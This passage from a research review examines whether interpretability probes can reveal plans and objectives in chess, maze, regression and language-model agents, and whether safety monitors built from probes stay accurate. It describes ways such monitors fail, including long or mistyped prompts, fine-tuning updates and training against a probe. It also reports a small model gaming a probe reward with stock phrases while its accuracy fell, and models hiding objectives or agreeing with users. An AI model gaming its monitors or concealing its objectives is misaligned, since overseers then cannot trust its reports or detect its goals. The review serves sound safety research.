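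This is the best evidence so far that Leela holds rival plans at the same time, and it rules out the possibility that Leela only ever follows one line. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all the moves add up to one, so lowering one move's logit automatically raises the others' probabilities. If two moves start at 50% each and an edit lowers the logit of one by 1, the other rises to 73%, even if the network computed the two scores independently.

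A network that compares moves only at the output could still be searching, since a search program also scores its candidates separately and then picks the highest. But in a search, the scores would have to reflect how each line turns out. They could instead reflect how much the position resembles others in which that first move was good, and patching the third move's destination would then disrupt that resemblance. Cruz says that he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The small number of puzzles is another reason for caution, since the four types for which he shows results contain between 36 and 111 each.

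### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

All the chess evidence so far about single lines of play comes from puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that it gets wrong.

The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's own output stage to the activations of an earlier layer. This shows which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labels or training. Leela rescales its activations after every step, so the researchers had to keep the rescaling while switching off everything else in the later layers. The moves chosen this way made sense, and in a tournament between the layers, playing strength rose from a rating of about 600 at the first layer to about 2,270 for the full network, with most of the improvement in the last few layers.

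But the lens also revealed many puzzles in which the right move appeared at a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

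Perhaps look-ahead simply fails in these positions, and the middle layers find the right move by luck. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests:

- Patching the third move's destination had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, as in solved puzzles.
- Setting the single important weight in the layer-12 head to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles.
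- A probe could name the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

Some of these effects were smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the network already gives the correct move a lower probability. But the look-ahead contributed to the right answer. Among puzzles where the look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the top choice one layer before the end, setting that one weight to zero removed the move from the top in 29.9% of cases.

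#### What overrides the solution

Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. They used Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a handwritten evaluation, to calculate how much each layer's preferred moves would change measures such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favoured attack, and the later ones put more weight on safety.

They then edited the activations in the opposite direction. The best setting made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this type of edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Edits in random directions had much less effect.

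This is good evidence that a preference for safety plays a part. It doesn't show that the edit worked only by letting the network play solutions that look-ahead had already found, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had got right. Chess puzzles often reward bold moves, so an edit that favours bold moves would help with many of them whether or not the network had already found the answer.

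The final layer improved the engine's results on solved puzzles, so the preference isn't simply a defect. The training objective also favoured the correct move on the forgotten puzzles. Leela learns to imitate the results of its search program, and when the researchers ran that program on these puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its search to the correct move. A preference that suits most positions probably carried over to rare ones where it does harm.

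#### The consequence for probes

In a forgotten puzzle, the network computes the right continuation but plays a different move. A probe can read the continuation, and interventions confirm that it affects the output, yet a researcher who relied on the probe would predict the wrong move. The interventions show that the computation contributes to the output, but not that it outweighs everything else that contributes.

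Leela's second output, which estimates who will win, gives a particularly clear case of a network's choice not matching its evaluations. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela actually played. The comparison requires running the network separately on the two later positions, so it doesn't show that Leela had both values available when it chose. Still, reading the network's evaluations, even accurate ones, would not have revealed which move it was going to play.

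Late layers may also override correct answers outside chess. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which language models had the right answer in their middle layers but replaced it in late layers, because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. Their own causal experiments cover only one chess network, so they don't show how common such overrides are.

### Fitting a line within a single run

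Regression is a much simpler task than chess or Sokoban. Its advantage for probing is that researchers know the optimal answer exactly, so they can label it without looking at the network's behaviour.

In the usual experiment, a transformer receives a list of pairs, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, followed by a new x, and has to predict the matching y. Every y in a list comes from the same hidden weights w, as y = w · x, sometimes with noise added. The hidden weights change from list to list but the transformer's own weights stay fixed, so it has to work out the relationship from the examples each time. The standard solution is least squares, which chooses the w that minimises the sum of the squared errors (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

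Akyürek and colleagues, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), trained transformers on this task and probed them for the least-squares weights and for the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, which several methods use to compute those weights. Small non-linear probes could decode both from deep layers but not from the input. The poor score at the input matters because a strong enough probe could do some of the regression itself. The sum became decodable in earlier layers than the weights, as expected if the network uses the sum to compute them. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

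#### Several methods, one answer

Finding the solution doesn't reveal how the network got there. Von Oswald and colleagues argued for gradient descent in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2023). Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of η, one step gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

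η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is a sum of the example answers yᵢ, each weighted by how well its xᵢ matches the new x. A simplified attention layer, without the softmax that normally rescales its weights, can compute this sum exactly, and a stack of such layers can carry out several steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that simplified transformers trained on the task behaved much like this construction.

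Other methods would give the same final answer. Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a single hidden weight. The sum of the products xy is 2 + 8 = 10 and the sum of the squares x² is 1 + 4 = 5, so the least-squares weight is 10/5 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent replaces w with w + 0.1 × (10 − 5w). An alternative based on Newton's method improves an estimate a of 1/5, by replacing it with a(2 − 5a), and multiplies the result by 10. If a starts at 0.1, the two methods produce these estimates of w:

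| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

A probe on the last layer of a deep network would read a number close to 2 in either case. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to compare the estimates in successive layers with the steps of each method. In this example, gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method soon reduces it much faster. The comparison can still mislead if a layer performs more than one step, or if the network mixes methods. Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformers' predictions best matched different standard methods depending on the depth of the network and the amount of noise.

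#### Optimising without weighing alternatives

A network that solves a regression problem in this way is a learned optimiser in the broad sense. But neither method in the table does the kind of search that the chess and Sokoban studies looked for, because each improves a single estimate instead of choosing among several candidates.

A network could also solve the task by something closer to search. If its training lists had used only 20 different sets of hidden weights, it could store all 20, check how well each fits the examples and choose the best. It would then have candidates, a value for each and a choice based on those values. On a list that used one of the 20 sets, a probe for the least-squares weights could succeed just as well on this network as on one that used gradient descent. A list with a new set of weights would distinguish the two networks, because the first would choose the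 nearest of its 20 stored sets.

Jenner and colleagues point out that studies of this kind use networks trained, for research purposes, on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve. Such tasks make exact labels possible, but they also make the results a poor guide to chess, where a network has to implement look-ahead alongside many heuristics.

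## Objectives: whether a probe can show what a system aims at

Even if probes showed that a maze agent compares routes before it moves, and which route it will take, they might not show what it is trying to reach. If the route ends at a piece of cheese in the top-right corner, the agent's goal could be the cheese or the corner.

A probe might read the agent's plan, the location of an object such as the cheese, or an estimate of how well the game is likely to go. All of these change from maze to maze, while the agent's objective, the criterion it uses to choose moves, can stay the same. Any of them is easy to mistake for the objective.

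Decoding an object's location does not show what the agent aims to do with it. A mouse needs to know where the cat and the walls are whether it is running towards the cat or away from it. Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks retain information they don't need.

A value estimate comes closer to showing what a system aims at. If the estimate rises whenever a researcher moves the cheese nearer, and moving other objects has no effect, it is probably about cheese. But training fits the estimate to the reward, and the agent's moves may depend on something else. In nearly all of Leela's forgotten chess puzzles, the network rated the position after the right move higher but played a different move.

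### Why objectives are hard to label

Researchers can't train a probe for an agent's objective on examples from a single agent that always heads for cheese, because every example has the same label. They could vary the labels by training several agents with different objectives, but then they would have only as many independent examples as agents. Separately trained networks also encode information differently in their activations, so a probe fitted to one would usually be meaningless on another.

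Even with many agents, the labels would be uncertain. Researchers know which reward they used, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with it. In a well-known example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents with a reward for reaching cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right corner for the first agent, but for the others it could be anywhere in a top-right region, which ranged from 2×2 to 15×15 squares depending on the agent.

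Suppose the agent was trained with the cheese always in the corner, and a researcher wants a probe for the column it is heading for. One layer holds the cheese's column, c, and the corner's column, k. Both vary with the size of the maze, but they are equal in every training maze. Any probe of the form w₁c + w₂k therefore predicts the column perfectly in those mazes if w₁ + w₂ = 1, and ordinary fitting that starts from zero weights gives w₁ = w₂ = 0.5.

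If the cheese is in column 2 of a maze whose corner is in column 10, the probe outputs 6, a column that contains neither. Other probe weights that fit the training mazes equally well would output 2 or 10. The output of 6 therefore reflects the fitting procedure and is not evidence about the agent's objective.

Telling the two objectives apart takes mazes in which they lead to different places:

| Maze | Agent that seeks cheese | Agent that seeks the corner |
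|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top-right corner | Top right | Top right |
| Cheese at the bottom right | Bottom right | Top right |
| No cheese | No fixed destination | Top right |

But once the agent has run in the second and third kinds of maze, its behaviour shows what it aims at in those mazes, without a probe. A probe trained on labels taken from that behaviour would also not be an independent check on it. The probe is useful only if its readings remain accurate in situations that nobody can set up as a test.

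### An agent that seeks both

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others, it headed for the top right instead.

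A model predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy using only three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was far away. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

The same figures would fit an agent with a single criterion that gives weight to both the cheese and the corner, and less to whatever is far away. The difference matters for probing because an agent that switches between goals might have activations that mark its current goal, but an agent with a single mixed criterion need not.

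On either account, this network provides examples of both choices, which an agent with only one destination can't. A researcher could train a probe to predict, from the network's activations at the first step, whether the agent will go for the cheese. The probe would have to beat 82.4% accuracy to be of interest, since anyone can measure those three distances in the picture.

#### Channels that track the cheese

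Mini and colleagues inspected activations directly instead of training a probe. They looked at the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, and found eleven that were active where the cheese was. To test them, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's location, though not only through it.

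Editing the channels partly redirected the agent. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured this by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The agent was hardest to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the corner.

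These are good interventions, but they seem to change where the network locates the cheese rather than whether it seeks cheese. Another experiment in the study supports this reading. The researchers computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted it from the network's activations. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, and often behaved exactly as if the maze contained none. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to head for the cheese.

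*Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* (2024), an informal essay, describes how this can happen. An agent whose objective is fixed in the function it uses to value outcomes may still go somewhere new if someone changes its information about the world. Other agents might store the objective in variables that someone could rewrite. If the maze agent is of the fixed kind, its attraction to cheese lies in the later weights that take the eleven channels as input. A probe on those channels would then locate the cheese equally well in an agent that avoided cheese.

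### Objective detection

*High-level interpretability* (Colognese and Jozdien, 2023) proposed a research programme for detecting objectives with probes. It defines an internal objective as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to the agent's target outcome. The mechanism may be a search or a set of heuristics.

The criterion must involve information about the target, so they expect the parts of a network that select actions to track the target's current location. They don't expect those parts to need to track irrelevant objects.

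The experiments used maze networks from Langosco and colleagues' study, with about 1,500 maze images at a time. One kind of linear probe used the activations at a single position in a layer to predict whether a given object was there. The first experiment probed for the cheese's location in a network that seeks cheese, one that goes to the top right, and one with random weights. In the middle and later layers, the probes did best on the cheese-seeking network.

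In the second experiment, Colognese and Jozdien added a red gem, which the cheese-seeking network had no reason to approach. Probes could read the locations of the cheese and the mouse (the agent) from the network's middle and later layers, but they read the gem's location only about as well as in the random network. Colognese and Jozdien then sketched a safety check in which an agent would be judged to have the wrong objective, and shut down, if a probe read the gem's location better than the cheese's.

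The gem was already harder to read from the input image, so its low scores in later layers don't show by themselves that the network had discarded it. The comparison with the random network helps with this, but the researchers did not edit any activations to see whether the network used what the probes read. They present the experiments as an initial exploration and admit several gaps in the method:

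- It needs a list of candidate targets in advance.
- It can't tell an agent that seeks an object from one that avoids it.
- It fails for the top-right corner, because all the networks kept track of that location.
- It has no way to find the action-selection mechanism. They assumed that it was in the middle or later layers.

The failure on the corner is the most serious because the corner is the unintended goal that some of these agents had learned. The researchers also concede that their theory does not yet separate an objective from other information an agent needs to act, such as the positions of walls.

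A reader also objected to the theory, which treated probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information. The reader pointed out that this contradicts the data-processing inequality, and Colognese and Jozdien accepted the correction. It weakens the theory more than the experiments, since the scores can still show that information about the cheese is easier to read from one network than from another.

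A deeper objection is that there may be no single objective to find. Jozdien had earlier looked for one in a network's weights by retraining a small agent for a second reward and examining what changed. The attempt failed, partly because retraining changed much besides the objective. One commenter thought agents were unlikely to internalise a single objective at all, and expected small agents to have separate heuristics that different situations trigger. The maze agent's divided behaviour fits that expectation.

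### Toy models with known rewards

None of these experiments used a network whose objective was known for certain, so nobody could tell how often a probe for objectives gets the answer right. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk from early in the Sokoban project, Garriga-Alonso proposed building small models with a known internal representation of reward and testing whether probes could find it. Researchers would then try the successful probes on more realistic models and use what they learned to build better toy models. He guessed that planning networks hold candidate plans along with evaluations of how well each one serves the objective, and that probes could detect those evaluations.

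The proposal is right to start with known rewards, because a probe that can't find a reward someone put there is unlikely to find one that nobody knows about. It is difficult to make the toy models realistic while staying certain that the label is correct. Garriga-Alonso reports that it was very easy to find how his first models planned, but he came to think those models were unrealistic, so he turned to a network that learns Sokoban by itself.

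That network is more realistic, but its label is less certain. The researchers know what they rewarded, but the network may not represent that reward anywhere. Later work on the network found competing routes but no clear evaluation of them. Garriga-Alonso said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the programme was still in fairly early days. Its aim was to understand how small models represent long-term goals and turn them into action, and then to look for the same machinery in large language models.

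### Goal positions in a language-model agent

Language-model agents have a practical advantage because researchers can change the goal by changing the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on navigating grids written as text. The prompt showed the whole grid, with the goal square marked G, and included an instruction to reach it in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

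The researchers wanted to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort towards the goal. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had tackled the same problem through behaviour, by estimating what a model can do from subtasks and measuring how far it uses those capabilities on the full task. Arghal and colleagues looked at the activations too. They recorded them at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and again after it had finished reasoning. A probe received an activation and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. (A fifth label covered the space outside smaller grids.)

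#### What the probes found

On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe with 1,024 hidden units labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The figures in the study's conference slides are 74.7% and 31.6% for the same grids, but the gap is large in both sources. Arghal and colleagues say this gap suggests that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

The design of the linear probe makes that conclusion doubtful. Within one grid, the activation is the same for every square and only the coordinates change, so a linear probe can only divide the grid with straight lines and give each label one unbroken region. It could not reproduce scattered walls even if the activation encoded the position of every wall linearly. A linear probe with separate weights for each square would be a fairer test.

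The non-linear probe located goals only approximately. Using activations from before reasoning, it recovered 83% of goal squares on 11×11 grids, according to the slides, but only 15% of the squares it labelled "goal" were correct. It therefore labelled five or six squares for each real goal, mostly clustered around it. When the researchers took only the most likely square, it was exactly right about 80% of the time on the smallest grids and 40% or less on the largest, though the average error stayed below two squares.

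After reasoning, the map was harder to decode from the activations. Overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, recall for the goal fell from 83% to 56%, and precision fell from 15% to 4%. But the next move became easier to decode. A small transformer that predicted the agent's next ten moves got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Its predictions of the first five moves together were better with the activations from before reasoning, at 7.3%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the layout of the grid towards the immediate choice of action. The model may still have access to the layout, because it can attend to the grid in the prompt, and the map probes use activations from only three tokens at each stage.

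#### Whether this reveals an aim

The probes decoded the location of a square that was already labelled as the goal in the prompt. A model told to stay away from G would also need to represent G's location, so decoding that location doesn't by itself show that the model pursues G.

The study's behavioural tests give more evidence about what attracts the agent. In some grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Such grids would be good for testing a probe for objectives, because the stated goal and the key are in different places. However, the probing experiments used grids with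 only the stated goal.

Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They took this as a sign that many failures come from a faulty internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That may be true of some failures, but probably fewer than the figure suggests. Often two of the four directions lead towards the goal, so an inaccurate map will make many bad moves look sensible by chance. Among moves that were *not* optimal on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were optimal on the real one. In those cases, the simplest explanation is that the probe, not the agent, misread the grid.

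#### The intervention

Unlike the objective-detection experiments, this study included a preliminary intervention. The researchers took pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, including attempts at the tokens where the probes had read the map. Copying all the layers changed the move, but only at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer.

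The successful edits provide little evidence about the probes. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to giving the model a different grid to read, and replacing the activations just before the answer is close to copying the answer. The failed edits are also inconclusive, because later layers can recover the original position from tokens that the edit didn't change. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the decoded information causally affects behaviour.

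Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie probe detects whether a model's denial of a particular goal is false, so nobody has to know how the model represents that goal in its activations. But someone has to ask about the right goal, because a model that truthfully denies fabricating citations may still be steering customers towards Bird Labs.

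## Whether a probe stays accurate when inputs, model or training change

A probe that detects the property researchers care about has still been fitted to one network's activations on one set of examples. Researchers will want to use it on new inputs, on updated versions of the network, and perhaps during further training. Each of these uses can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit the probe and the data it is later applied to. The most detailed evidence on the effects of this shift comes from probes that monitor language models, but it could affect probes for plans or objectives in the same way.

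### Longer inputs and longer conversations

Kramár and colleagues built probes to flag prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short single prompts. They then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by large amounts of ordinary code, and on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request has little effect on the average in a long prompt. Suppose the request's 100 tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt, but with 900,000 the average is almost −1 and the probe misses the request.

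A probe called MultiMax uses the highest token scores instead. This avoids dilution but causes false alarms, because a long prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design, which computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. These are some of the error rates, in percent. The weighted error combines all nine tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

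| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 5.4 |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 2.4 |
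| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, and an ordinary test on held-out data might not have revealed this weakness. The probe was among the best designs on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, although those tests used a different model and different tasks. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but required 22 times the resources.

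Improving the probe's design helped less with multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become harmful over several messages. The selected probe missed 26% of these, about twice as many as the prompted language model did. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. None of the classifiers was reliable when requests were deliberately disguised.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a prompted language model. The probe decides cases where its score is very high or very low and passes the rest to the language model. A version that sent 8% of prompts to the language model had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. At one setting, the combination outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and often overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. Google has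 since drawn on these findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

### Typing errors

A tiny change in the input can affect a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) introduced typing errors into prompts for three language models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. A single mistyped letter rotated the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, while its length hardly changed. A 50° rotation moves an activation by about 0.85 times its length (2 × sin 25°). But about ten tokens later, the rotation had fallen below 15% of its original size.

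Small edits near the end of a message can be a problem for probes that read only its last token, as many do. David and colleagues fitted such a probe to Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 harmless and malicious prompts from 29 datasets. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, mostly near the end, such as a mistyped letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of malicious prompts that the probe detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so anyone who checked only AUC would have missed most of the drop in detection.

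In a harsher test, they put a typo in every second word. The table gives the change in detection rate in percentage points, again at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | Errors mostly near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Non-linear, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
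| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Reading more tokens almost eliminates the problem when the errors are close together. When they are spread throughout the message, a plain average includes all the disturbed activations, while attention and MultiMax can give them less influence. A more powerful probe doesn't help if it still reads only the last token; a non-linear one lost 12.5 points.

David and colleagues also tried two repairs that keep the single-token linear probe. Adding random typos to the training data reduced the loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. The second repair appends about 30 tokens of fixed text to the user's message, then fits and reads the probe at the end of that text. This reduced the loss to 0.6. By that point in the text, the disturbance has mostly faded, but the activation still carries information about the message. The system discards the extra text before the model replies,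 so the user never sees its effect.

The same study found that unfamiliar datasets were a larger problem than typing errors. When David and colleagues left each dataset in turn out of training and tested on it, AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, even without typing errors. The fixed text helped here too, but the linear probe still detected only 47% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, up from 39%. All the probe results come from one layer of one model.

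### Updates to the network

Developers often modify a language model after release. They may quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save memory) or fine-tune it (train it further on new data). LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. QLoRA does the same with a quantised model.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether a probe fitted before a model update still works afterwards. The study used linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, is high-stakes, contains personal information, or asks for something the model should refuse. It made 2,520 comparisons, covering six layers, up to twelve updates per model and five versions of each probe.

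| Update | Median change in AUC | Cases where AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Cases where AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and it apparently leaves the activations mostly unchanged too. The comparisons reuse the same two models and a few fine-tuned versions of each, so the exact percentages could be quite different for other models. But the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough that it probably isn't due to the choice of models.

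Some probes also deteriorated much more often than others. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for the personal information probe but only 8% for the refusal probe. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the difference, but other fine-tuning targeted refusals and the refusal probe remained fairly accurate. Duan could partly predict which probes would deteriorate from measurements made before the update, but recommends using such predictions only to decide which probes to retest first.

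The updated models usually still contained the information. In 42 cases, Duan fitted new probes to these models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Suppose, for example, that a layer has two numbers and the original network stores a property in the first, so the probe's weights are (1, 0). If fine-tuning moves the property to the second number, the old probe still reads the first and fails, while a new probe with weights (0, 1) works perfectly.

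Another repair takes less work because it needs no labels. Researchers run the same prompts through both versions of the model and fit a map that turns the new activations into the old ones. In the toy example, the map would swap the two numbers, and the old probe would work again. Duan tried this in 216 cases and judged that 111 needed repair. The map repaired all 111 by a fairly lenient standard, which required recovering at least half the lost AUC or raising AUC above 0.70. For personal information, AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

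This repair would be riskier for a probe for a network's plans or objective. Duan's labels describe the prompt, and a prompt that contains a phone number still contains it after the update. But fine-tuning could change the plan itself. A map that makes the new activations resemble the old ones might then cause the probe to output the plan the old network would have made. Researchers would need new labels from the updated network to rule that out.

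### Training against a probe

Developers could also use a probe's readings to train the network, for instance by penalising activations that the probe classifies as dishonest. The probe might detect faults that don't show in the output. But training against the probe could make it less reliable, since a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

Suppose two activations in a layer, a and b, both make toxic replies more likely, and a toxicity probe reads only a. Training that penalises high probe scores could make the replies less toxic, or it could reduce a while b still produces the same toxic replies. Both changes lower the penalty equally, but after the second, the probe gives toxic replies a low score.

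Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured how much accuracy probes lose in this way. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and asked it to respond to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier judged which replies were toxic, and linear probes learned to predict its verdict from the activations. Wehner and Fritz used the probes in two kinds of training:

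- *Preference training.* The model wrote five replies to each comment. Training then made the reply with the lowest probe score more likely and the one with the highest score less likely. For comparison, another version used the text classifier to choose the replies.
- *Penalised fine-tuning.* The model learned to imitate toxic comments, with the probe's estimated probability of toxicity added to the training loss. The purpose was to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

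Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The tests after training covered the probes used in training, probes held out from it, and new probes fitted to the changed model.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
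| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Probes lost the most accuracy after preference training that used the text classifier and no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score creates training pressure to keep the features that the probe reads. Another possible explanation is that the few toxic replies left after training with the classifier were borderline cases, which would be harder for any probe to detect.

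When probes were used as a penalty in fine-tuning, they lost a little accuracy, and new probes recovered it. Wehner and Fritz think training mostly lowered the scores of all replies without changing their order. AUC depends only on the order, so it would stay high, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more toxic replies until someone reset the threshold.

These results are encouraging but weak. Each version ran only once, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the penalty's apparent reduction in toxicity, from 38% to 35%, is a difference of three replies. The preference training was also a mild test, because all the replies came from the original model, so training never rewarded a new kind of reply for getting a low score. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether the model stopped processing toxic content or only stopped expressing it. They also cite work in which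 models did learn to escape detection under some training setups.

In a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy's *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether a very small language model would solve an arithmetic puzzle. When the students used the probe's score as the only reward to train the model, the average score rose to 0.99 in one run while measured accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32. In another run, the model filled every response with stock phrases from worked solutions, whether or not the sums were right.

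### The dispute over using probes in training

Critics call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". They mainly argue that developers need some test that isn't used in training. If developers train only on behaviour, they can still examine the activations for signs that the model is hiding something. If they train on the activations too and the warning signs disappear, they may have fixed the problem or only hidden it, and they have lost an independent way to find out which. Critics also worry about the burden of proof, because a company that finds the technique useful may adopt it unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment.

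Supporters of research on the technique reply that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that whether internals are a worse measure than behaviour is an empirical question. Some aims, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching, may be easier to specify through internals. If one linear probe stops working on a model, other probes or tools might still work. Some supporters also doubt that much would be lost, since no lie detector is yet reliable enough to serve as the final test.

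Researchers disagree about whether to refit the probe repeatedly during training. Refitting keeps its readings current, but it also steadily pushes the network to become unreadable by any probe of that kind. If the probe is frozen instead, researchers may still be able to fit a new one afterwards, as Wehner and Fritz did. They also disagree about whether it is safer to use the probe only to score finished outputs, without sending its gradients back through the network. Avoiding gradients is evidently not enough to keep the score meaningful. The preference experiment and the student project both avoided them, and the probes stayed accurate in the first, but the score became meaningless in the second.

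The critics' argument seems strongest for hidden objectives. Wehner and Fritz could check their results against the text of the replies, but if an objective never shows in the output, the probe might be the only evidence of it. After training on the probe, there would be no other evidence to check whether it was still accurate.

### Few examples of the behaviour

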